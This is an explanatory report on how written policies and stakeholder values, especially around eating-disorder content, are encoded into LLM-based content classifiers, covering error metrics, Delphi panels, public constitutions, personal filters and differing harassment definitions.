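# Encoding Explicit Rules and Stakeholder Values into LLM-Based Content Classifiers

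## What a content classifier is and where rules and values enter it

A content classifier assigns a piece of content to a category, or gives the probability that it belongs there. The content may be a comment, a photograph, a video or a conversation with a chatbot. The category is usually something people want to find and limit, such as harassment, spam or promotion of self-harm. Engineers long built classifiers from lists of banned words or from large collections of examples that people had sorted by hand. With a large language model (LLM), a program that learns from huge amounts of text and can follow instructions in ordinary language, someone can instead write down what counts as harassment and have the model apply that definition. Much of the difficulty then lies in deciding what counts as harm, putting it into words, and checking whether the model applies those words correctly.

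*Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) defines a content classifier formally. The input is an instruction, a policy P and a piece of content C. ("Policy" is the industry's word for a rule document, which is any written text that tells a classifier or a human annotator what belongs in a category.) The output is the probability that C violates P, and the operator picks a threshold above which the content counts as a violation. The content can include more than the post itself. The paper's example prompt also includes the account's name, biography, country, follower count and recent posts.

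Some classifiers sit beside a chatbot and check its conversations. Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025), in *CoPE*, name Llama Guard and ShieldGemma as examples, and warn that they may not suit moderating what people post on a platform. Platforms run their own classifiers for that. TikTok's *California AB 587 Social Media Companies Terms of Service Report* (2026) describes an automated check before a post appears. The system removes the post if its confidence in a violation is high, and passes less certain cases to human reviewers. TikTok adds that in 2024 over 96% of its automated removals came before anyone had viewed the content, which measures speed, not correctness. Classifiers also label stored data so that researchers can measure how common a kind of content is, or so that engineers can get training examples for another model.

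### What a change of rule costs

Content policies change over time. According to *Case as Judge* (2026), a change can add new labels, shift the boundary of an existing label, or lead to a different outcome for the same content. Suppose a platform that has acted only against posts promoting starvation decides to also restrict posts that display calorie counts. The work required depends on where its classifier stores the rule.

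A keyword filter's rule is its list of banned words. If someone adds "calories" and "kcal", the change takes effect at once, but the filter then also catches nutrition lectures and misses "c4ls". Palla, Redondo García and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-as-Prompt*, note that small alterations were always enough to get round such filters. Context is a worse problem than spelling. Shrestha, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Thigh gaps and filtered snaps*, imagine a video of someone on a treadmill, captioned "strong and healthy", with the words "72 hours only water!" laid over the picture. A filter that checks only captions would pass this video.

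To build a classifier from labelled examples, annotators sort content according to guidelines, and training adjusts the model's internal parameters until its outputs match their labels. The rule exists only in the pattern of the examples, so there is no list to edit. To change the rule, the platform must revise the guidelines, label again and retrain. Palla and colleagues call relabelling old data "often impractical", but a team that skips it trains on a mixture of old and new rules. Platforms also often run a separate model for each policy, as Chakrabarti and colleagues point out, and policies differ by country and product. Newer and larger models have not by themselves removed the need to retrain. *Summarize, Judge, Refine* (2026) describes multimodal models (which take in images as well as text) that engineers tune directly on policy labels, and every new policy still requires retraining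 the full pipeline.

Another group of systems consists of language models tuned to a fixed list of harms. The survey by Chakrabarti and colleagues places Google's ShieldGemma, Ai2's WildGuard and OpenAI's omni-moderation in this group. The underlying model handles nuance better than older classifiers did, but the categories are part of its training. A platform that wants a calorie-count category has to retrain the model or wait for the developer to do it. Until then, the platform relies on the developer's view of which harms deserve a category.

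Finally, some models take the rule document as part of their input every time they run. The model may be a general one with the document in its prompt (policy-as-prompt) or one trained to apply whatever document it receives (a policy-following classifier). Changing the rule means editing the document. Willner and Chakrabarti (2024), in *Using LLMs for Policy-Driven Content Classification*, recommended writing policies for this purpose but judged general LLMs too slow and too expensive for production use. Their later paper with colleagues on CoPE, a policy-following classifier, reports a response time under 200 milliseconds on a single data-centre chip. That may still be too slow for real-time filtering, for which the same paper gives a limit of 100 milliseconds.

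The edit is easy to make, but it does not guarantee the intended change in behaviour. Palla and colleagues observe that checking whether a prompt conveys a policy's intent often means comparing the model's decisions with human labels or expert judgement. A platform that moves a boundary therefore still needs people to label enough content near it to test the classifier, though less than training would require.

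In practice the types overlap. Llama Guard 4 has its own taxonomy of harms but can be partly adjusted through the prompt, and TikTok runs keyword lists, trained detection models and LLMs side by side.

### Value, rule, label and action

In the popular "What I eat in a day" videos, people film their meals, and many show the calories beside each plate. Michigan Public (2025) describes one young woman who showed a croissant, her only food that day, and another who showed lean proteins and vegetables totaling 1,800 calories. Deciding what to do with such a video involves a value, a rule, a label and an action, and people who argue about "the classifier" are often arguing about different parts of that decision.

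The value is what somebody wants protected. Shrestha and colleagues interviewed 12 professionals who work on body image and eating disorders, and held focus groups with 18 people who had had an eating disorder. One focus-group participant wanted to ban any content that states a person's weight or calorie limits. Another, who had weighed food and counted calories for years, described how long it took to stop. But one of the professionals pointed out that many viewers would see such content without being harmed, and suggested separate categories for people at risk and for everyone else. Some people also use the format to get better. McMaster University's *What I Eat in a Day* recommends creators who film their meals to document recovery and support others. So there are at least two things to protect, the safety of people at risk and other people's access to content that is harmless or helpful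 to them, and they conflict.

A rule puts some ranking of those values into words. The TikTok guidelines that took effect in September 2025 prohibit showing or promoting "extremely low-calorie diets". They allow "restrictive low-calorie diets", but only for adults and outside the recommended feed. The section on disordered eating does not mention calorie counts shown on screen.

A label is a judgment about one item under the rule. The 1,800-calorie video seems to fall under neither of those provisions, regardless of the numbers in it, and the focus-group participant who wanted numbers banned would presumably object. The croissant video is harder to label because the annotator has to decide whether one day's food amounts to a diet, and then whether that diet is "extremely low-calorie" or merely "restrictive", and the guidelines give no figure to divide the two. People who sort the same material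 for other purposes classify it differently. The coding scheme in *Assessment of Accuracy, User Engagement, and Themes of Eating Disorder Content* mentions "What I Eat in a Day" series under the theme of encouraging the development or continuation of eating disorders, which is a much more serious description than anything in TikTok's wording.

The action is what happens next, which may be removal, an age limit, exclusion from recommendations, a warning, or nothing. The platform can change the action without changing the labels. For example, in *Fruit juice diet* (2023), the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, considered two Facebook videos in which a woman praised a diet of nothing but fruit juice. The Board upheld Meta's finding that neither video broke the rules, but its members disagreed about what action to take. A majority wanted Meta to stop paying creators for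 extreme diet content. Some members doubted that this was the least intrusive remedy. Others wanted to go further, by restricting access to adults and possibly adding a label with health information.

### Where the value can drop out

The fruit juice case also shows how a rule can leave out part of the value behind it to protect another value. Meta's rule at the time prohibited instructions for drastic weight loss only when they appeared together with terms associated with eating disorders, and a companion rule covered promotion of eating disorders themselves. The woman in the videos had eaten nothing solid for almost a year and encouraged her interviewer to try the diet. The Board thought the videos promoted eating practices that could be dangerous in some circumstances. But nobody in them used terms associated with eating disorders, so they stayed up, and together they drew more than two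 million views. Meta included the requirement because it wanted people to be able to talk about their bodies and diets, and the Board agreed that a removal rule without it could suppress too much.

Labels can then depart from the rule. Meta gave its reviewers an internal list of eating disorder signals that consisted almost entirely of hashtags, though Meta described it as non-exhaustive. The Board worried that reviewers who relied on the list would focus on the most explicit posts and enforce a narrower rule than the public one. Palla and colleagues note that annotators sometimes misunderstand policies. Annotators also disagree with one another. Discretion might help in some cases, but Chakrabarti and colleagues point out that platforms mostly do not let frontline reviewers use it. A reviewer who sees that a video defeats the purpose of a rule must still apply the rule as written.

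The model may also learn something other than the labels. If most of the restricted videos in a training set had numbers on screen, a model could do well by detecting numbers, and would then flag a marathon runner's meal plan. High accuracy does not rule this out. The same labels can also produce classifiers that disagree. Chakrabarti and colleagues cite research in which moderation classifiers of comparable accuracy classified the same content inconsistently because of differences as small as the random seed, the arbitrary number that starts the random parts of training.

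Policy-as-prompt replaces training labels, which can be misread, with the model's interpretation of the policy document. Palla and colleagues warn that changing the document's paragraphs to bullet points can alone change the output.

### Counting the errors

Developers test a classifier by comparing its output with reference labels, the labels they treat as correct. Suppose a test set has 1,000 videos, 100 of which violate the rule according to the reference labels.

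| | Reference label: violation | Reference label: no violation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier flags | 80 | 40 | 120 |
| Classifier passes | 20 | 860 | 880 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The 40 harmless videos that the classifier flags are false positives, and the 20 violations that it misses are false negatives. The usual measures follow from the counts:

- Precision is the share of flagged videos that are violations: 80 / 120 = 0.67.
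- Recall is the share of violations that the classifier flags: 80 / 100 = 0.80.
- The false positive rate is the share of harmless videos that the classifier flags: 40 / 900 = 0.044.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which falls sharply if either is low: 2 × 0.67 × 0.80 / (0.67 + 0.80) = 0.73.

Plain accuracy, the share of all verdicts that match, is 940 / 1,000, or 94%. That is only four percentage points higher than the 90% a classifier would get by never flagging anything.

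Precision also depends on how common violations are. If the same classifier runs on 10,000 videos that still include only 100 violations, and its recall and false positive rate stay the same, it catches 80 violations and flags 440 harmless videos. Its precision drops from 67% to about 15%. A test set in which one video in ten is a violation therefore overstates the classifier's precision on a platform where one in a hundred is.

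Moving the threshold trades one error for the other. If the operator raises it, the classifier flags fewer videos, which usually improves precision and can only lower recall or leave it unchanged. F1 alone can't determine where to set the threshold. A classifier with a precision of 0.80 and a recall of 0.67 has the same F1 as the one in the table, but it misses a third of the violations instead of a fifth. Whether it is better depends on how bad it is for a harmful video to reach someone who is ill, compared with removing a recovery diary. That ranking is part of the value and can't be derived from a formula.

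### Why agreement with labels is not agreement with values

All of these numbers depend on treating the reference labels as correct. Suppose that the labels in the table came from a rule that ignores calorie counts, and that a panel of people who have recovered from eating disorders reviews the same 1,000 videos. They accept every existing label except those on 60 videos with calorie counts, which they consider harmful. All 60 are among the 860 videos that both the labels and the classifier passed. By the panel's standard there are 160 harmful videos, and the classifier caught 80. Recall falls from 0.80 to 0.50 and F1 from 0.73 to 0.57, even though the classifier has not changed.

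A plan by the Monash University team that ran the interviews and focus groups has this difficulty. In *Aligning and Auditing Large Language Model (LLM) for Harmful Content Detection*, Shrestha, Xie and colleagues (2025) turned what participants told them into 67 rules for an LLM, such as one against content that promotes body-size challenges. They proposed having professionals and people with lived experience vote on the rules, which is an unusually careful way to turn values into rules. But they planned to test the result by comparing the LLM's classifications with a collaborating university's existing categorisation of TikTok videos, which they call the gold standard. Human evaluators from diverse backgrounds would also review the output, partly by checking it against the same categorisation.

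If the university's coders worked from a different idea of harm, a high score would show that the LLM agrees with the coders, perhaps despite the 67 rules. A low score could mean that the LLM failed to apply the rules, or that it applied them well and the participants care about things the coders did not look for.

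## Drawing rules from experts, affected people and the public

The 67 rules in the Monash plan came out of conversations. Shrestha and colleagues began with the 12 professionals, ten of them specialists in body image and eating disorders and two from support services, and spoke to each for about an hour. They asked, among other things, how to tell harmful content from ambiguous or safe content. From the answers and earlier research, the team drew up eight categories to look at more closely:

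- weight loss and other changes to body shape or size
- weight-loss or performance-enhancing drugs
- recovery from eating disorders
- cosmetic surgery and minor cosmetic procedures
- beauty tutorials
- food and nutrition
- exercise
- body checking, in which people examine their bodies on camera, on scales or with a tape measure

These categories only name topics, and many exercise videos and recipes are harmless, so a rule has to identify the harmful ones. To find out which ones people who had been ill would consider harmful, the team consulted experts by lived experience, meaning people whose expertise comes from having had the condition or suffered the harm in question.

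### From focus groups to 67 draft rules

The team recruited its 18 lived-experience experts through the Butterfly Foundation, a national eating-disorder service in Australia. Fourteen women formed three groups, two gender-diverse people formed a fourth, and two men formed a fifth. For safety, the team excluded anyone under 18 or currently ill. The foundation also reviewed the wording and activities in advance and sent an observer to the first session.

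Each session lasted 90 minutes. According to the team's discussion guide, *Focus group with experts by lived experience*, participants talked about the role of social media at different stages of illness and wrote a short manifesto for the government. They then imagined that the government had accepted the manifesto and built an AI into social media, called "Pikachu AI" in the guide. They wrote rules for this AI by listing what it must not show and what it could show in each of the eight categories. The guide allows 20 minutes for writing the rules, or two and a half minutes per category.

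That is enough time to collect strong opinions and examples, but not to draft usable rules. The researchers drafted the rules afterwards, from their analysis of the interviews and focus groups. According to Shrestha and colleagues, Rule 1.1 covers content showing people with "emphasized visual ribcages, collarbones, or other bones that suggest underweight bodies". Rule 1.3 covers "size challenges" such as the A4 waist challenge, in which people hold up a sheet of paper to see whether their waist is narrower than the page.

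In one interview, a professional described a TikTok account on which a very underweight person had posted body checks for years, while commenters asked for diet tips. TikTok declined to act because the account's owner never mentioned eating disorders. Rule 1.1 would cover this account because it depends on what the pictures show, not on the captions. It would also seem to cover a recovery diary that includes an old hospital photograph. Some participants might have wanted that. One worried that people in the early stages of an eating disorder compare their symptoms with those on screen, decide they aren't really ill, and don't look for help. But participants had mixed views on recovery content, and the wording of Rule 1.1 doesn't settle how to treat it.

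Participants also raised concerns that could not become rules about a post, so a classifier that judges posts one at a time can do little about them. They said that the comments under a cheerful post, such as one about a fat person getting married, could do more harm than the post did good. They also described the effect of an algorithm repeatedly recommending the same ideal, and of never seeing anyone who looked like them in recovery stories.

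It also matters who took part. At least 14 of the 18 had had anorexia, most were white women, and the team acknowledges that it heard less about bulimia and binge eating. Excluding people who were ill or under 18 was a sensible precaution, but it left out many of the viewers the classifier is supposed to protect. An open survey can reach some of them. *Social Media, Eating Disorders, and Self-Harm Risk* (2026) reports a survey by the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American charity, that drew 2,670 responses in under two weeks, 1,164 of them complete. Teenagers who answered reported more harm than adults on almost every measure. NEDA also notes that disordered eating in men often centres on building muscle, which a rule about visible bones would miss.

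People chose to take part in the survey, so its percentages can't be generalized to all social media users, and NEDA asked about experiences but didn't draft any rules. Still, one response expressed a value that rule-writers could easily overlook. The respondent wrote that social media was the only place to find others going through the same thing, and wanted people to stop trying to "silence and censor" those who are struggling.

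### The Delphi method

Researchers who write rules on other people's behalf need to check that those people accept them. The Monash team chose the Delphi method, which health researchers often use to find out where experts agree. Panel members separately rate a list of statements. The organisers then show them the group's ratings, revise or add statements in response to comments, and ask the panel to rate the unsettled ones again. After two or three rounds, they keep the statements that have reached a level of agreement set in advance.

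Shrestha and colleagues planned this in two stages. First, a six-member steering committee would review the 67 rules one by one. Two members were co-authors and did not vote, so a rule needed three of the remaining four votes (75%) to pass. The committee could also suggest changes and new rules, and rules that failed were revised for a second vote. The four voters were professionals or experts by lived experience, but Shrestha and colleagues do not say how many there were of each. If there were two of each, a rule needed support from both groups to pass, but if there were three of one, those three could pass a rule without the fourth.

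In the second stage, a panel of 24 professionals and 24 experts by lived experience was to vote on the rules in two rounds, and the committee was to revise failed rules after each round. As of October 2026, the team does not appear to have published results from this panel or from any test of the classifier. In January 2026, Shrestha and colleagues still described the Delphi method as something future research could use. The 67 rules are still a draft, and there is no evidence on whether a classifier that uses them does better than one that uses a platform's own guidelines.

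A completed Delphi study on a related question gives a better idea of what such a panel produces. In *Development of guidelines for giving community presentations about eating disorders*, Doley, Hart and colleagues (2017) looked at how speakers can teach the public about eating disorders without making anyone worse. They thought it unethical to test this by exposing people to talks that might bring on symptoms. People who write rules for content classifiers have much the same problem, since they can't ethically show harmful videos to people at risk to see which ones do damage.

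Doley and colleagues searched websites and academic articles for advice to speakers and turned it into 179 statements. Their 26 panel members were professionals or people who had been recovered for at least two years. Members rated how important each statement was and how helpful or harmful it would be, usually once for an adult audience and once for teenagers. After the first round, the researchers sent members their own answers alongside the group's averages, and added statements that members had suggested. This brought the total to 192 statements, or 367 when each audience is counted separately. The panel endorsed 208 of the 367, about 57%.

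Half of the panel had left by the third round. Doley and colleagues compared the first-round ratings of those who stayed and those who left on ten randomly chosen items, and found a significant difference on only one. This is somewhat reassuring, and the panel settled most items in the first round. But the disputed items go to later rounds, when fewer panelists are left to vote on them.

### How the count decides the outcome

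Doley and colleagues counted the ratings of professionals and people with lived experience separately. Under their *Criteria for classifying questionnaire statements*, the panel endorsed a statement only if at least 80% of each group rated it essential or important. A statement went to another round if both groups were between 70% and 79%, or if either group was above 80%. It failed if both were below 70%. The criteria don't cover a statement with 75% in one group and 60% in the other. The same thresholds applied to the ratings of helpfulness.

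Two statements from the first round show why the separate count matters. The numbers of people in brackets are inferred from the percentages that Doley and colleagues report. They fit a panel of 11 professionals and 15 people with lived experience better than the 10 and 16 given in the article's text. The last column applies the same percentages to a panel with 24 people in each group, like the one Monash planned, and rounds the results to whole people.

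| Statement | Professionals | Lived experience | Pooled | Pooled, 24 in each group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speakers who have had an eating disorder should be prepared to address common myths (adult audience) | 45% (5 of 11) | 93% (14 of 15) | 73% (19 of 26) | 69% (33 of 48) |
| Presenters should explain how dieting affects the body's regulation of weight (teenage audience) | 91% (10 of 11) | 57% (8 of 14) | 72% (18 of 25) | 75% (36 of 48) |

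In a pooled vote the two statements look almost the same, at 73% and 72%, even though the groups took opposite sides on them. A pooled threshold of 80% would reject both statements, and one of 70% would accept both. Under Doley and colleagues' rule, neither statement was endorsed in the first round, but both went back to the panel because each had strong support from one group.

On a panel of 24 professionals and 24 people with lived experience, a pooled vote with Monash's 75% threshold would adopt the statement about dieting, which the professionals favoured, and reject the one about myths, which the people with lived experience favoured. If each group had to reach 75% separately, neither statement would pass. Shrestha and colleagues do not specify which count they would use. If they pooled the votes, a rule could pass with the support of all 24 professionals and only 12 of the people with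 lived experience.

A pooled result also depends on whom the organisers recruit. With 10 professionals and 30 people with lived experience, the result would be 81% for the statement about myths and 66% for the one about dieting, even if the percentages within each group stayed the same.

Counting by group avoids this problem, but it gives each group a veto. When a group is small, a few members can use that veto. Three of 11 professionals were enough to keep a statement below 80%. For content rules, a veto also favours the side that prefers the default, so the choice of default can matter as much as the threshold. If a panel votes on what a platform must not show and a rule fails, the content stays up. People who say that a kind of video hurt them would then lose to professionals who doubt it. The organisers could instead restrict disputed content until the panel agrees, which would favour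 the other side.

Someone also has to decide who belongs in which group. For example, two of the 12 professionals the Monash team interviewed had experienced an eating disorder themselves.

By counting the groups separately, Doley and colleagues found a disagreement that a pooled vote would have hidden, over whether speakers should tell teenagers that dieting often causes weight gain. Of the professionals, 91% thought this important to include and all of them thought it helpful. Among people with lived experience, the figures were 50% and 43%. Public health campaigns have often used this message to discourage dieting, which gave the professionals a reason to support it. But one panel member with lived experience objected that it treats weight gain as something to be afraid of, which conflicts with the aim of preventing eating disorders. The panel never agreed on the statement, though both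 groups supported explaining other harms of dieting. Doley and colleagues suggested that researchers test whether the weight-gain message does damage, since a vote can't settle that.

### Consulting a larger public

A panel of 48 people can vote on 67 rules, but thousands of people would probably struggle to vote on all of one another's suggestions. Researchers have worked on this problem mostly for chatbots, which developers may train to follow a written list of principles called a constitution.

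In Collective Constitutional AI, a 2023 project, members of the public proposed principles and then voted on a subset of them. *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method without voting, Grounded Constitutional AI, which draws principles from text people had already written. Some of this text comes from annotators who chose the better of two chatbot answers and explained why, and the rest comes from a survey that asked people what principles an AI should follow in general.

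The explanations matter because a choice alone can be misleading. In one example, a user types a sentence with nonsense words, and both answers politely ask for clarification. The annotator preferred the longer answer because the shorter one asked the user to rephrase "in English", which seemed dismissive. Without that explanation, an observer might conclude that people like detail. A content label has the same limitation. If a focus-group participant rejects a video with calories on screen, the label alone doesn't show whether she objects to the numbers, the size of the meal or the person's body, and each objection would lead to a different rule.

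The method has four steps:

1. A language model rewrites each explanation or survey answer as one or more general principles.
2. Software converts each principle into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and groups principles whose numbers are similar. For the survey answers, Bell and colleagues use a form of grouping designed to keep different sets of values represented in proportion, with a group standing for at least three statements.
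3. A language model summarises the five principles closest to the centre of each group.
4. The method scores the summaries and keeps the best. Principles from the comparisons score well if they predict which answers people preferred. Principles from the survey score well if they lie near the centre of all the survey principles.

Each step can lose part of what a person said. Bell and colleagues give the example of a person who asked for an AI that is friendly, avoids vile or unethical responses, remembers past conversations and is always respectful. The three principles listed as the result cover friendliness, vile responses and memory, but not respect. Respect may have seemed redundant, or the example may be abridged, but the person who made the request would notice the omission.

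Step 4 scores principles by their closeness to the centre, which Bell and colleagues call a "soft proxy for consensus". But a principle can be close to the centre because it resembles what many people wrote, even if some of them would vote against it. A principle that only a minority cares about could survive the proportional grouping but be dropped at the final selection because it is far from the centre. In a Delphi study, by contrast, panel members see the finished statement and can reject it.

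The annotators' explanations and the survey complement each other. Bell and colleagues found that the explanations dealt mainly with whether an answer was direct, correct and helpful, while fairness, safety and tone came up much more often in the survey. They think this is because people who compare ordinary answers from a well-behaved chatbot rarely see anything dangerous to object to. A platform that asked users only about posts they had recently seen would similarly tend to miss rare but serious harms.

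To evaluate the method, Bell and colleagues compared the constitution it produced with one from Inverse Constitutional AI, an earlier technique that infers principles from people's choices without their explanations. Survey participants overwhelmingly preferred the new constitution, both for themselves and for general use, and found it more morally grounded, coherent and pluralistic. When the researchers trained a model on each constitution, the two models scored about the same on standard tests of reasoning and bias, but answers from the model trained on the new constitution put noticeably more emphasis on ethics, safety and non-discrimination.

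The evidence is mostly that people liked the text. Unlike the old constitution, the new one used annotators' explanations and included principles from the survey, so people's preference for the whole document doesn't by itself show which change they were responding to.

### What a classifier would still need

Constitutions of this kind give a model instructions about its own answers, such as "AI should not provide vile or unethical responses". A content classifier has to judge other people's content, often made for an audience that neither the author nor the model can see. A chatbot could follow this principle by refusing to write a starvation diet, but the principle gives no basis for deciding whether a stranger's video about fasting for Ramadan belongs in the same category as "72 hours only water!".

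Using such a principle would take further work that none of the four steps covers. Someone would first have to turn it into a question about a piece of content, by naming the category and saying what falls just inside and just outside it. For "vile", the rule document would need to say whether quoting an insult to condemn it counts, and how much context the classifier should consider, such as the caption, the comments or the rest of the account. People would then have to label real examples for a test set.

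It also matters whose values the principles represent. The annotators and survey respondents were thinking about AI in general, and few of them probably had calorie counts in mind. A platform might learn from their principles that it should protect vulnerable people, but not that showing "how many grams of sugar" on screen can be harmful, as one of the Monash professionals suggested.

The Monash rules are closer to what a classifier needs because they already describe content. But "emphasized" in Rule 1.1 leaves a lot to judgement. For example, a labeller would have to decide whether a swimwear photograph emphasises collarbones or merely includes them.

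### When groups cannot agree

Better wording won't resolve some disputes, such as the one over calorie counts in food videos. In those cases, a platform can adopt one compromise rule, write separate rules for different groups, or match each user's filter to their sensitivities.

A single compromise rule is practical because everybody can read it, the same post gets the same result wherever it appears, and the platform needs only one set of labels to test its classifier. A compromise can also build on points that everyone accepts, instead of settling midway between opposing views. The panel that couldn't agree to warn people about weight gain did agree on the other harms of dieting, and a speaker could give a good talk about those.

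However, people agree most easily about extreme cases. Shrestha and colleagues found that most of the harmful content their participants discussed was subtler than explicit promotion of eating disorders. A platform that adopts only the rules everyone accepts may therefore end up with roughly the rules it already had. Broader rules can cover too much. In a companion paper, *Automated Content Moderation Governance in terms of body image and eating disorders*, Shrestha, Xie and colleagues (2025) warn that automated systems may block useful content about recovery, and they consider blanket bans on whole categories unworkable. Such blocking would harm the person in NEDA's survey who objected to censorship.

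One Monash professional proposed separate categories for people at risk, which would let a platform apply stricter rules where the risk is higher. Doley and colleagues asked their panel to rate statements separately for adults and teenagers, so the panel could endorse a statement for only one of those audiences. Communities could also set their own rules. NEDA found that people who mainly used Reddit, where volunteers moderate topic-based communities, reported less harm on most measures than users of other platforms. They were also the most likely to say that peers offered support resources, at 27%.

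That is suggestive, but it doesn't show that local rules caused the difference, because Reddit also relies more on text than TikTok or Instagram do, and different people use it. The same survey also suggests a risk in leaving communities to themselves. Respondents who said that social media had triggered eating disorder thoughts or behaviours were more than four times as likely as the others to have joined a private dieting or "thinspiration" group, where members share images meant to inspire weight loss. A group like that could write clear rules that all its members agree with but that protect the content that makes them ill.

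To apply rules for people at risk, the platform has to know who they are. It could ask, but people with eating disorders often hide the condition or don't recognise it. It could infer who is at risk from what people search for and watch, as some focus-group participants proposed, but then it would be guessing about the health of many people who never agreed to it. Each additional set of rules also needs its own labels and tests.

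Personal filters avoid sorting people into groups. Participants in the Monash focus groups liked the idea. One said a tool should be customisable because "it's very different for everyone", and another imagined an AI that would ask viewers after a video whether they wanted anything hidden in future. Gajewska, Wawer and colleagues built a personal filter for hate speech in *Who Decides What Is Harmful?* (2026). Each user's profile has a threshold between 0 and 1 for each of ten dimensions, including insult, violence and dehumanisation. A low threshold means the user is sensitive to that kind of content.

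When a new post arrives, a language model acting as manager picks one or more of three "expert" models to assess it. The experts are language models instructed to act as a sociologist, a linguist and a psychologist. The manager gives them information about the user's sensitivities. If their assessments differ, the manager can call on another model that imitates the user's judgement. A final model combines the assessments and decides whether the post counts as hate for that user.

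The profile changes with feedback. New users start from the median of the population. When a user flags a post, the system looks at each dimension on which the post's severity *s* is below the user's threshold *t*, and moves the threshold towards it:

*t*(new) = (1 − α) × *t* + α × *s*

The learning rate α is 0.1 + 0.2 × (1 − κ), where κ is the number of posts the user has rated divided by 100, up to a maximum of 1. Suppose a new user's threshold for violence is 0.60 and the first post they flag has a violence score of 0.30. Then α is 0.298, and the threshold falls to about 0.51. After 100 ratings, α is 0.1, and the same flag would lower the threshold from 0.60 to 0.57. If a user doesn't flag a post whose score is more than 0.1 above the threshold, the system raises the threshold by the same formula.

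Gajewska and colleagues report up to 32% better accuracy than systems without personal profiles. This is the best of several comparisons, and part of the gain comes from how they define the task. They treat each user's own judgement as correct, so a system that gives everyone the same answer must be wrong for somebody whenever users disagree. The result supports the idea that a filter can learn personal differences in what people find hateful, but it doesn't show that filtering by those differences makes anyone better off.

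The update rule also adjusts the threshold for every dimension on which the flagged post scored below it, including dimensions that had nothing to do with the complaint. This can wrongly make a user appear much more sensitive to some kinds of content. For example, if the new user flags a post for its insults and the post has a violence score of only 0.05, the threshold for violence falls from 0.60 to about 0.44.

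Personal filters don't remove the need for common rules either. Gajewska and colleagues say that a platform must maintain baseline safety standards alongside users' preferences, so someone still has to decide what content to block for everyone. A personal filter also learns from content that has already reached the user. One Monash participant wanted harmful posts filtered out before anyone saw them, saying that trigger warnings and blurred images "don't do anything".

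Eating disorders pose a more basic difficulty, because a person who is ill may want the content that is making them worse. Participants described a culture of competing to be the skinniest. Someone in that competition would have little reason to flag a body-checking video, and a system built like the one for hate speech would treat the lack of a flag as tolerance and let more such content through. In NEDA's survey, only 2% of teenagers said they reported harmful posts, compared with 9% of adults.

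## What a usable definition of a harm category contains

Developers usually define a harm category in a sentence or a short paragraph, about the length of one of the Monash draft rules. Several have published definitions of harassment this short, and some content counts as harassment under one definition but not under another.

OpenAI's *Moderations*, the reference page for its classification service, defines harassment as content that expresses, incites or promotes harassing language towards any target. This is partly circular, since the reader must already know which language is harassing. NVIDIA's *AEGIS* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2024) gives annotators a much longer paragraph, which covers bullying, rude or insulting remarks to an individual, and singling someone out for a protected characteristic such as race or disability. *ShieldGemma* (2024) defines harassment as malicious,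 intimidating, bullying or abusive content aimed at another individual.

Two other taxonomies have no harassment category. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark from the nonprofit MLCommons that tests how chatbots respond to hazardous prompts. The benchmark puts threats and psychological abuse under nonviolent crimes, sexual harassment under sex-related crimes, and demeaning people for sensitive personal characteristics under hate. Meta's classifier *Llama Guard 3 8B* divides harassment in much the same way because its categories are based on an earlier MLCommons taxonomy.

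Suppose a user asks a chatbot for a note to put through a neighbour's door, and the chatbot writes one that calls the neighbour vermin because of the political party he supports. The note contains no threat and no false claim about him.

| Definition | What decides the case | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Any target counts, and hateful content about unprotected groups (OpenAI's example is chess players) is harassment | Yes |
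| AEGIS | Insults to an individual count, and political affiliation is on the list of protected characteristics | Yes |
| ShieldGemma | The note is abusive and aimed at an individual | Probably |
| AILuminate | Responses may demean or dehumanise people for their political affiliation | No |
| Llama Guard 3 | Political affiliation is not on the list of sensitive characteristics, and the note contains no threat | No |

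A reader could still argue that the note is psychological abuse under AILuminate, but the benchmark's rule on political affiliation suggests otherwise. The disagreement partly reflects different aims. AILuminate sets a minimum for AI systems everywhere and leaves providers free to be stricter, while NVIDIA separated harassment from hate partly to match its own organisational values. NVIDIA's later classifier, *llama-3_1-nemotron-safety-guard-8b-v3*, still lists them as separate categories.

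Paraphrasing a definition can also change how a text is classified. In *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, Berlin and Swanda (2026) compared published definitions with their own at Cisco. Llama Guard 3 has no harassment category, so they assembled one from several of its other categories. Their version ends with a clause on the abuse or bullying of individuals, which matches the acceptable use policy on Meta's page, not the classifier's list of hazards. With that clause, the neighbour's note counts as harassment.

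### The ten parts of a Cisco constitution

Cisco is writing a separate rule document, which it calls a constitution, for each kind of harm or attack in its taxonomy. The one on harassment runs to more than 300 lines. Berlin and Swanda started from three existing definitions of harassment, found in a public description, a workbook for human labellers, and a prompt inside the software. These conflicted on points such as whether criticism of a public figure's professional performance counts as harassment. The team merged them and wrote down a ruling on each conflict.

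All the constitutions have the same ten parts:

| Part | What it contains | In the harassment constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | Code, version, parent category and links to outside standards | A taxonomy code and the conservatism level |
| Definition | A general statement of what counts | Helping or encouraging someone to harass, intimidate or abuse a real person or identifiable group |
| Key terms | Required elements with inclusions and exclusions, and a flowchart for checking them in order | A real target, hostile personal intent and targeting behaviour |
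| Evaluation scope | The unit to judge | The whole conversation, with evidence adding up across turns |
| Behaviours | Types of conduct, each with a definition | Threats, bullying, stalking, doxxing (publishing someone's private details) and others |
| Conservatism | What to do when unsure | HIGH: flag only if every required element is unambiguously present |
| Intent and content | Two separate labels | What the user is trying to do, and what appeared in the conversation |
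| Boundaries | Rulings on what falls just inside or outside | Individuals and groups, overlap with violence, escalation over several turns |
| Examples | Conversations with labels and reasons | Cases that count and cases that do not |
| Edge cases | Rulings on ambiguous content | A new ruling for every disagreement the team investigates |

Cisco's one-paragraph definition would cover the neighbour's note, because it includes hostility based on characteristics that are not protected. The constitution might not cover it, although the neighbour is a real target and the hostility is personal, because targeting behaviour must be sustained, coordinated or threatening, and this is a single note without a threat. But Berlin and Swanda count a single note insulting a Jewish classmate with racial slurs as targeting behaviour, because they consider slurs inherently severe, so someone would have to decide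 whether "vermin" is severe enough.

According to Berlin and Swanda, every rule is included because removing it would leave some boundary case unresolved. They did not test this by removing parts one at a time, so they have no measurements of how much each part contributes, but their examples show what can go wrong when a part is missing or badly written.

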